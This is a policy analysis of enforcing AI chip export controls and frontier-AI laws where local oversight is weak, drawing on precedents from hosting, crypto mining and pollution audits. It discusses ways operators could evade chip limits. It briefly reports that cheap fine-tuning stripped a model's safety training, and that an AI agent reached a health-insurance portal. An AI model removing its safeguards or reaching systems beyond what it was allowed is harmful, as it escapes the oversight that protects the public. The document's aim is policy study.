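BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. To get a chip's TPP, the manufacturer's figure for multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, is doubled and then multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 494.75 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

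2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

A data centre crosses the limit when it makes 758 H100s available to the companies concerned (12 million divided by 15,832 is 757.96). The National Law Review (2026) gives the same figure for H100s, and a figure of 223 for the newer B300 chips.

At 40 percent of their top speed, 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, roughly a ninth of the 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield gives for training GPT-4, released in 2023. The same chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the American government set in 2023 for reporting training runs. The limit is therefore well below what a leading developer needs to train a model, which gives BIS some room for error if providers undercount.

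An operator might try to stay under the limit by spreading chips over several buildings, so BIS counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. Developers have good reason to link sites, because the largest clusters need more power than a single building can supply (Tom's Hardware, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*).

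A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of twenty unrelated operators. Training one model on all 14,000 would be difficult without the links that would bring the sites under the rule. Answering users' questions with a finished model is much easier to divide, since each question can go to a different site. Each operator would see only its own 700 chips, and a regulator could work out the total only if every host country collected and shared customer lists.

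#### Who checks the owners?

The rule depends largely on what sellers know. Under American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so sellers can't protect themselves by not asking. BIS expects them to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to produce them. The checks must cover whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, because BIS says companies might otherwise escape the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

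If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. This stops sales to data centres that withhold information, but may not stop sales to those that lie convincingly. Suppose two data centres buy chips in a country where the company register shows only the name of whoever filed the papers. An honest one reports that it can't establish who is behind a customer, and loses its supplier. A dishonest one produces a signed declaration naming a local businessman as the owner, and the seller has no public record to check it against. Weak public records then hurt the more honest firm, though a seller that does its own research may catch the dishonest one.

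The provider also has to check who its customer's clients are. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the control extends to a customer outside the listed countries who trains or supplies models for an end user inside one. A data centre in Thailand could therefore need a licence to serve a genuine Thai software firm because of that firm's contract with a company in Shenzhen. The data centre isn't a party to the contract, and a Thai court might not make the firm disclose it.

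The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The exception excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, and the seller must file information with BIS to rely on it. It spares a lot of ordinary business, but outside observers can't easily tell whether a chip is ranking products or training a language model. A customer could switch from one to the other a few weeks after the filing. The rule forbids this without a licence, but officials can enforce it only if they find out about the switch.

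#### Disclosure and old customers

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". But these data centres also have a reason to keep quiet, because some of their past business may have been illegal. According to The National Law Review, BIS now claims that a 2023 rule already prohibited such business where companies from the listed countries were the main users of a data centre, for which it applies a 50 percent test. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says that cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power was not an export.

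An operator that applies for a licence may therefore give BIS evidence of an earlier violation. A large public company will probably apply anyway, since other people know who its customers are. A small provider in a country where nobody inspects may choose not to, and those who apply by the 90-day deadline would then mostly be the operators who were easiest to find.

The new control gives data centre operators in Johor a duty that operators in Virginia don't have. The National Law Review points out that it doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. Those data centres' Chinese customers may still come under other laws.

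#### Countries that tolerate evasion

BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the American control system. It can also put foreigners who take part in the evasion on the Entity List. When BIS reviews applications for licences to export to the five named countries, it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates with American enforcement, according to a second article in The National Law Review (2026).

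Such threats may work on a government that can enforce the rules but chooses not to. But import restrictions won't give a willing ministry more inspectors, and may leave it with less money to pay them. It is hard to tell from Washington whether a government is unable or unwilling to enforce the rules, because one that gains from the trade can also claim to lack staff.

BIS previously gave host countries a larger role. In 2024 it offered to approve data centres in advance if they gave details of their customers and security, and Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe. The November rule abolished that authorisation. A weak government's assurance might not have been reliable, but requiring one at least gave officials on both sides a reason to discuss a site before the chips arrived.

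### What Malaysia would know about its data centres

A country that hosts data centres may have few of the records it needs to oversee them. Malaysia's trade ministry, for example, does not yet have details of data centres' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in the article, finds this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had promised their clients confidentiality.

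He adds that colocation firms, which provide the building, power and cooling for other people's machines, may not know who uses the machines. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, mentions a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. If the report is right, YTL could have truthfully given an inspector a customer list that didn't include Alibaba.

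On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that a new law would make data centres disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. He said some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), 55 of the 117 approved data centre projects were operating. The government expects to put a bill to parliament in 2027, after the American deadline. Data centres will have to declare only the chips that are under US export controls.

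Import figures alone wouldn't reveal re-exports. If a tenant brings in 1,000 chips in January and flies 800 out in March, its declaration of 1,000 imports is still true. Electricity data could help, because a data hall that has lost most of its chips should draw much less power.

Power use is too coarse a measure to detect small numbers of chips. The American limit of 758 H100s would fill 95 servers. Each server can draw up to about 10 kilowatts, so together they would need around 1.25 megawatts, assuming cooling adds 30 percent. That is 2.5 percent of the load in a data centre that uses 50 megawatts, and normal variation from week to week could easily hide it. The Vanguard USA cites Tom's Hardware's judgement that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone. The minister had not said whether operators must give serial numbers or whether officials would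 visit, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that a lack of physical audits could undermine the plan. With serial numbers and a few surprise visits, the government could find missing chips without relying on estimates from power use.

Malaysia also has money at stake. Data centres have brought it nearly US$100 billion of investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 12 November Johari said that the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. By 24 November, a day after the United States put Megaspeed and linked companies on the Entity List, he said that agencies were verifying the matter, and he referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister. American pressure is a likelier explanation for the change than an increase in Malaysia's capacity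 to investigate over those twelve days, although police inquiries may have begun earlier for other reasons.

### Hosting firms that shelter criminals

Governments have long tried to hold another kind of provider, the "bulletproof" hosting firm, responsible for its customers. These firms rent servers to people who run phishing sites, spam or ransomware, and ignore complaints about them. In 2018, Dutch police seized the servers and business records of one such firm, MaxiDed, which allowed Noroozian and colleagues (2019) to study it from the inside in *Platforms in Everything*.

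MaxiDed worked mainly as a marketplace, offering customers servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies. The company that owned a machine dealt with a reseller and might never learn who was using it. If one supplier cancelled, MaxiDed had many others. Noroozian and colleagues found few points in this supply chain where an intervention would have done MaxiDed much harm. But its profit margins were very slim, so even a small rise in costs might have ruined it. The other option was to take down the marketplace itself, as the police did.

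A company barred from renting AI chips could use resellers in the same way, and a data centre's customer check would show only the reseller unless the reseller told the truth about its clients. MaxiDed's second advantage would help less with a large training run, which needs hundreds or thousands of scarce chips in one place for weeks. Few providers could replace those chips at short notice, whereas a phishing site needs one ordinary server, and the market had more of those than it could sell. MaxiDed is a much closer precedent for someone who wants a few dozen chips to run a finished model for fraud or hacking.

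Sanctions on such hosts have had mixed results. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that they accused of serving the ransomware gang LockBit, and Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline in Amsterdam. In July the US Treasury sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group. Aeza needed only a new company and a different set of records to move its network addresses after that listing. In November the Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, which it said Aeza had used for the move.

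The servers of MaxiDed and Zservers were in the Netherlands, which has capable police and courts as well as fast connections. Dutch officers could seize the machines once they had a case. The people behind Zservers and Aeza were mostly in Russia, beyond the reach of Western courts. An AI provider with its chips in a cooperative country and its managers in an uncooperative one would probably lose the chips first. Those chips are far more expensive to replace than a phishing server.

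### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run halls full of specialised chips that use a great deal of electricity, much like AI data centres. The chips perform calculations that earn the miners new coins. China hosted almost half of the world's Bitcoin mining in spring 2021, and it ordered miners to stop that year.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimates each country's share of Bitcoin mining from the network addresses of miners who work together in "pools". Its estimate for China fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22 percent in September, too quickly for miners to have rebuilt an industry of that size. The Cambridge researchers suggested that covert miners had been hiding their location behind foreign addresses and then became less careful. The ban therefore removed perhaps half of China's share, a large effect,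 but one of the world's most capable states failed to find the rest even though it controls the grid.

Officials sometimes helped hide the power use. Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, received a life sentence in 2023 for bribery and for abuse of power over a mining company he had supported. Chinese state media reported that the company ran 160,000 machines, which used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and that Xiao had told officials to falsify statistics and reclassify the power use. Most of this happened before the national ban, but any plan that relies on electricity data has the same weakness, because the figures pass through local officials who may have a reason to change them.

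Many of the cryptocurrency miners expelled from China moved to Kazakhstan, which had cheap coal power but soon ran short of electricity. The grid operator cut off registered miners easily. Unregistered miners were harder to reach, and the energy ministry believed they were using about twice as much electricity as registered ones. In early 2022 the authorities closed 106 illegal mines, and the financial monitoring agency linked some of them to well-known businessmen, including a brother of former president Nursultan Nazarbayev.

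The timing of the closures suggests that the mines had political protection. A power company could hardly overlook a cryptocurrency mine that draws tens of megawatts, yet the closures came only after the unrest of January 2022, when the Nazarbayev family lost much of its influence. The power shortage had also become an emergency by then, which gave the government another reason to act. Meanwhile, registered miners had borne the power cuts, much as a rule that relies on disclosure would first affect honest data centres.

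Bitcoin mining is easier to hide than AI training. Each mining machine works almost independently and needs very little bandwidth, so a miner can spread machines across many small sites. Chips that train one model have to exchange huge amounts of data constantly. Running finished models falls somewhere in between. A hidden AI site would also need staff who can maintain expensive servers and a customer willing to trust it with valuable software. Bitcoin mining therefore probably overstates how much AI computing could be hidden, though Kazakhstan is a fair guide to what happens when a site is in plain view and its owner has influential friends.

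### A data haven in the North Sea

HavenCo openly tried to escape oversight. The company opened in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform off the coast of Suffolk, England. The Bates family had occupied the platform since the 1960s and called it an independent principality. HavenCo offered to host almost anything, with exceptions such as child pornography and spam, and promised customers that no foreign court could reach their data. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, describes its failure in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012).

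It never had more than a handful of customers, many of them gambling sites, and it depended on others for almost everything. Fuel and staff came by boat or helicopter. Its internet connection ran through companies on land that were subject to ordinary courts, and it never got the fast cable it had advertised. Most customers also had homes, bank accounts or offices in other countries, where courts could order them to hand over data wherever they kept it.

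HavenCo also had trouble with its host, the Bates family. When Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, wanted to take on a film-streaming business that was likely to infringe copyright, the family refused because it didn't want to provoke Britain. Lackey left in 2002 after a quarrel over money and control, and the family took over HavenCo. He had no independent court to appeal to. Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo needed law in order to work, because a company that puts its equipment beyond every other country's law has nothing to protect it against its own host.

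A compute provider would have far more money at risk. If an investor puts a billion dollars of chips in a country without reliable courts, a minister could demand a share or seize them all, which should keep many investors away from the weakest states. But larger hosts differ from Sealand, which lacked power stations, a domestic market and anything Britain wanted. A Gulf monarchy or a large Asian country has all three, and can offer investors guarantees that Sealand's Bates family couldn't.

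### Could a compute haven last?

A "compute haven" would be a country that attracts AI developers by leaving them unsupervised. Belfield's proposals suggest that such a haven could not last. He would let countries import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their oversight of AI. A haven would therefore soon lose its supplies, and a developer that wants to stay at the forefront needs new chips every year or two. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore enforce the ban.

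BIS already relies on a version of this threat, since a data centre that keeps unlicensed customers after February 2027 risks losing its future supply of chips. The threat is serious for a firm that plans to expand. A single B300 has about 3.4 times the TPP of an H100, so a provider stuck with old chips would quickly become uncompetitive.

A haven cut off by its suppliers could keep using the chips it already has. In a hypothetical example, a haven has 20,000 H100s at the cutoff, and 5 percent of the remaining chips fail beyond repair each year. After four years it still has about 16,300. At 40 percent of top speed, these could perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, two and a half times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. By then the leading developers would be far ahead. Whether the haven still mattered would depend on the most dangerous use of its old chips, and better training methods get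 more out of the same chips each year.

Suppliers could also refuse repairs and software updates, but BIS has been reluctant to go that far with ordinary operators. Its guidance, described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, said that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise follow the rules need not stop using or servicing the chips they have. An operator in a haven could hardly count on the same treatment, but could take parts from broken servers or buy them from the middlemen who already supply China. The host controls the electricity, so foreign suppliers can't switch it off.

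Another country could also sell chips to the haven. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, then withdrew the statement a day later. The Trump administration had just warned that using the chips anywhere might break American rules. China has had few chips to spare, judging by the scale of the smuggling. Belfield's argument assumes that all the important suppliers want to withhold chips from the same countries, so it will be much weaker if Chinese output grows enough to meet demand at home.

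Some host countries can bargain for easier access. The United Arab Emirates had prompted the same fear of diversion to China, yet it is not among the five countries that BIS named in November. A&O Shearman reports that licence applications for the UAE carry a presumption of approval, following a July 2026 rule titled "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that transactions involving only certain preapproved entities need no licence. There may be sound reasons for this treatment, such as security promises that the other countries haven't made. But the UAE also has capital, cheap energy and, through the investment in World Liberty Financial, a business tie to the US president's family. A supplier that wants these things is less likely to carry out a threat to cut off the UAE's access.

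Controls also depend on suppliers being willing to stop selling. The Vanguard USA cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49 percent of new business, just under the 50 percent test in BIS's reading of its older rule. A limit that high still leaves a good deal of Chinese demand in the market. BIS can also be slow to cut off a buyer, as it was with Megaspeed.

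Belfield's argument is therefore strongest against a small state that openly defies its suppliers, as Sealand did, and has no other source of chips. Few governments would choose that position. A country can get most of the same business by signing every agreement, passing a disclosure law and then not checking the disclosures. Its suppliers would then have no obvious moment to cut it off.

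## What happens to oversight of AI developers where enforcement is weak?

Inspectors enforcing data-centre rules can count chips, but the developers who train models on those chips produce software. The laws that cover these developers mostly require written accounts of how they tested their models. If nobody checks the accounts, a careless developer's can look the same as a careful one's.

Two of the most demanding laws are the European Union's AI Act and Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Both select the most capable models by the number of calculations used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The Illinois threshold is 10²⁶, which only a handful of models exceed today, but analysts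 expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

The Illinois column below draws on LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), and a timeline by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

| Duty | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | What a regulator needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports | Documented tests and risk assessments | A published safety framework, and a report before each new model | Specialists who can repeat some of the tests |
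| Incident reports | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Another source of information, such as victims, network logs or employees |
| Outside audit | No yearly audit | Yearly, from 2028 | A way to test the auditor's work |
| Access for evaluators | The Commission can demand access to the model | Auditors get access, and developers must say how far outside evaluators took part | Engineers, computing power and a penalty for refusal |

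Incident reports are probably the hardest to check. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Even a capable state like Australia would have to pick such a visit out from ordinary traffic and work out who was running the software, or else depend on the developer to report it. The Illinois deadline also runs from the moment the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly may never have to report one.

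Employees are the other likely source of information, and anonymous tips like the one about Karni have worked before. SB 315 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern. It also lets staff use the attorney general's hotline. New York's similar law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In a country where the official who answers the hotline might warn the company, a sensible employee would probably not report a concern.

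### Regulators that have barely started

Under Illinois's AI accountability law, developers will send incident reports to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and private citizens cannot sue, so nobody else can enforce the law if that office lacks specialists or has other priorities. The state plans to charge developers fees to cover the system's running costs, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state has no record of enforcing it yet.

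In Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit requirement starts at $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)), and $3 million is 0.6 percent of that. If a developer could save $5 million by skipping a round of tests, a $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state were certain to find out, though bad publicity might. The EU can fine such developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

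The EU has more staff for the work, but not many. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office employed more than 125 people, whose tasks included promoting the use of AI as well as supervising it. BIS, which is itself overstretched, has roughly four times as many positions.

A capable state can choose to delay enforcement. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year so that companies could adjust. The absence of fines in 2026 is therefore not evidence of whether Korean officials could catch a violation.

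### Auditors chosen by the firms they audit

Governments short of specialists often turn to private auditors, as Illinois has done. The best evidence on how this works comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state's High Court introduced outside audits for heavily polluting plants in 1996 because official inspections were failing. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which was responsible for about 20,000 plants.

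Many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported, because plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Yet the rules against false reports looked strict. The board could strike off a dishonest auditor, a team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running.

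Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to new rules for two years:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
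- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, without warning the plant, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

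Towards the end, the colleges also took second measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that particles in boiler smoke were within the legal limit at 93 percent of plants, and just below it (at least three quarters of the limit) at 73 percent. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent over the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules wrongly reported 29 percent of readings as legal. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones. Duflo and colleagues could therefore rule out the explanation that the reform had simply attracted more honest auditors.

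The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, reports this as a 28 percent drop. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the board's penalties gave plants slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest report. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power, compared with under 10 percent for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

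The experiment has limitations. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. About 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a typical year under either set of rules. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

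#### What Gujarat adopted

The board introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funded the evaluation, reports that on-site rechecks had still not started by 2019. Officials read the audit reports themselves instead. J-PAL's statement that the board "integrated the tested reforms" is therefore too generous. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have held up the rechecks.

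The missing part matters because the changes support one another. Duflo and colleagues argue that a higher fee achieves little without rechecks, since the plant and the auditor can arrange a side payment. Random assignment makes this harder because the two may not know each other, but they can get acquainted over three visits a year. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the Gujarat model but made no changes, and factories there still certify their own compliance.

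A regulator must also use the reports it gets. Gujarat's manufacturers sued to end the audits, complaining that the board never acted on them. In 2010 the High Court kept the audits and ordered the board to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

#### How far the lesson applies to AI audits

SB 315 has the central weakness of Gujarat's old system because the developer hires its own auditor. It does set detailed competence requirements, screen auditors for conflicts of interest and require publication of the reports. Publication may help because outside researchers can spot implausible claims. But Gujarat's certification and rotation rules did not stop false reporting, so there is little reason to trust screening alone.

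An AI audit is also harder to recheck than a measurement of chimney emissions. Two teams measuring the same smoke with the same instruments should get similar readings, but experts disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous. An auditor can more easily establish whether a developer ran a test before release, whether the logs are complete and whether the published result matches them. A second auditor could repeat those checks on a sample.

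The market for AI audits will also be smaller. Hundreds of plants needed audits in Gujarat, so no single client mattered much to the auditing trade as a whole. Only a few companies will need an Illinois audit in 2028, and one that supplies a fifth of an auditor's income has more influence over that auditor than any textile mill had. A small market could also encourage honest reporting, because an auditor would find it hard to recover from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument in principle but note that concentration has not kept reporting reliable in the United States, where a few firms dominate credit ratings.

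Even an honest audit may reveal little if the standard is low. Illinois auditors will check developers against the act's framework requirements (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), but each developer writes its own framework. An auditor can more easily pass a company that promises "appropriate" precautions than one that promises particular tests. The Gujarat auditors, by contrast, had a limit in milligrams that the factories did not choose.

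### Firms with friends in government

The regulator in Gujarat wanted better information and was willing to use it, but a regulator overseeing a developer with political protection may prefer not to have it. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) studied this problem through workplace deaths in China.

Fisman and Wang collected records for 2008 to 2013 on listed companies in dangerous industries, such as coal mining, chemicals, metals and construction. The data cover 1,475 company-years and 1,332 deaths. They counted a company as politically connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a provincial or central government post of at least that rank.

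Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. They were also larger and more often state-owned, but after adjusting for such differences, Fisman and Wang found that their death rate was still two to three times higher. The same company also tended to have a higher death rate when it had connected executives than when it didn't.

The paper also examined enforcement at companies whose connections had changed during the period. In years without a death, newspapers reported major safety violations at 4.6 percent of unconnected companies and at none of the connected ones. This difference is based on few cases and could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The difference in environmental fines was clearer, with 17 percent of unconnected companies fined in a given year, compared with 7 percent of connected ones.

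Connected companies lost their advantage in years with a fatal accident, when they and other companies had the same rate of reported safety violations, about 16 percent. Over the 30 trading days after an accident, connected companies' shares fell by about 8 percent more than those of other companies. Connected executives often left within a year, but in 19 of the 26 cases where a company lost its connections this way, the executives ended up in senior jobs elsewhere.

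Fisman and Wang could not assign executives to companies at random, so something else may explain part of the result. Connected companies were more profitable, which suggests that their managers were not just worse at their jobs. Companies might also hide deaths, but when Fisman and Wang looked only at accidents with three or more deaths, which are harder to conceal, the rate was still more than three times higher at connected companies.

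Some provinces passed "no safety, no promotion" laws, which blocked the promotion of officials whose districts exceeded a ceiling on deaths. In provinces that introduced such a law during the study, the death rate fell by 86 percent at politically connected companies and by 30 percent at the others. The larger fall at connected companies remained after adjusting for a national decline in deaths. Changing officials' incentives seems to have worked even though the companies kept their political connections. However, the gap in environmental fines between connected and other companies appeared mainly where these laws applied. Fisman and Wang suspect that connected companies began using their influence to avoid pollution rules instead.

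Each fatal accident in a mine or on a building site prompted an investigation and gave the authorities a reason to stop protecting a favoured company. An AI developer that skips its safety tests may have no visible accident for years, so its protection could last longer, and the first accident could be very large. The rule tying officials' promotions to worker deaths would also be hard to copy for AI. Officials can count dead workers fairly reliably, but if their careers depended on the number of AI incidents in their district, they would have a reason to discourage developers from reporting any.

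### What a developer still needs from abroad

When the home government can't or won't supervise a developer, other countries still can if the developer needs something from them. One hypothetical developer leaves a strict country for a lax one, a second is a local company backed by its government, and a third adapts a model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are free to download.

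| What it needs | Developer that moves | Local favourite | Adapter of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Thousands, bought or rented | Thousands, often paid for by the state | One server, or a good home computer |
| Staff | Scarce specialists who must agree to move | Local engineers and some recruits from abroad | One person may be enough |
| Customers | Mostly in rich countries | Its own government and local firms | Possibly none |
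| Capital | Foreign investors | State funds, sometimes foreign partners | Very little |
| Who can still exert control | Regulators in its markets, chip suppliers, investors | Chip suppliers, foreign partners | The original developer before release, sites that host the weights |

#### Do AI developers move to escape rules?

A developer can move its registered office cheaply, but this does little to free it from regulation unless it also gives up its customers in the regulated markets. Crowell & Moring point out that the California, New York and Illinois laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever it is based. The AI Act also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, and most of them must appoint a representative there.

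The developer would also need chips. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors AI needs. He also cites an estimate that about three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and 15 percent in China. A developer could register on a small island and rent chips in Virginia, but American officials could still approach its provider. If it took its own chips to one of the countries BIS considers risky, it might need an export licence.

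Developers have threatened to leave a jurisdiction more often than they have done so. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the draft AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2025 the press reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California while the state's attorney general was examining the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied any such plan and later reached an agreement with the attorney general.

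Withholding a product is more common. Meta said in 2024 that it would not release its next models for images and text in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. When Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access about four weeks later with changes the authority had asked for. Italy did not control OpenAI's chips or staff, but access to the Italian market was enough to get a response.

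Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters in 2025 from China to Singapore, a country with strong institutions, and cut most of its staff in China. It had taken American investment, and American rules restrict investment in Chinese AI companies, so it seems to have moved mainly to keep its access to capital and foreign customers.

Gomes argues that strict controls push AI activity towards providers that Western regulators can't supervise. Much of his evidence concerns chip smuggling and employees who use forbidden AI tools at work. In one survey, 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used such tools. This evidence supports his point about users but is little help in showing where developers set up.

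The record so far is weak evidence about the future because the rules have been light. A company that would pay $1 million for a first offence in Illinois has no reason to relocate hundreds of engineers. If a government ordered developers to stop training their most profitable models, more of them might consider leaving, and a country with cheap power and its own chips might welcome them.

#### A local developer with its government's backing

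A favoured local developer needs no foreign customers if its own government buys the product. The home regulator may then be in the same position as the safety inspectors Fisman and Wang studied. Foreign suppliers have more influence. One example is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, the royal linked to the World Liberty investment. American officials worried about its ties to China. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under security commitments that the American and Emirati governments backed.

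That bargain covered the United States' main concern, keeping technology away from China. It is less clear that a supplier would risk a large contract over how thoroughly a customer tests its models.

Chip controls have not stopped China's own developers either. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite severe restrictions on its access to chips, and Gomes notes that the company claimed the model rivaled the leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app within days over its handling of personal data. But DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so Italians could still download and run it themselves.

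#### A developer that adapts open weights

Someone who adapts a published model skips the expensive part of AI development. Gomes reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that free programs can run compressed versions on home computers. He cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to remove such safeguards.

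The 20-cent experiment used a closed model that OpenAI let customers adjust over the internet, so the weakness isn't unique to open models. But OpenAI could see those customers' data and close their accounts, which nobody can do to a person who has the weights on their own computer.

Laws based on training calculations miss this kind of developer almost completely. In the EU, someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of its provider only if the change is significant. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the calculations in the original training, or about 3 × 10²⁴ for a model trained with 10²⁵. By a standard rule of thumb, adjusting a model takes about six operations for each of its parameters and each word fragment of training text. Ten short examples, repeated a few times, might come to 25,000 fragments. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that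 gives

6 × 70 billion × 25,000 ≈ 10¹⁶ operations

which is about 300 million times below the threshold. An AI Office with ten times the staff would still have no duty to enforce here. Other laws may apply to what the person does with the model, but these depend on local police and courts.

The adapter depends on somebody else having published a capable model, because removing the safeguards makes a model more willing to help with a crime but adds little to what it can do. The original developer can test for dangerous abilities before release and hold back the weights if it finds them, and a regulator in its home country can require this. After publication, a hosting site can remove the files but not the copies people have already downloaded. The hardest case is an adapter using a dangerous model published by a company with its government's protection, because the only regulator who could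 have stopped the release is the one least likely to try.

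## Which remedies work when local enforcement cannot be relied on?

When a regulator can't or won't act, other governments can train and equip its staff, put pressure on its superiors, hand more of the work to suppliers and informers, or monitor the technology remotely. Each approach suits some causes of weak enforcement better than others. Most also create a new decision that someone may want to influence with a bribe.

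### Training and equipping officials

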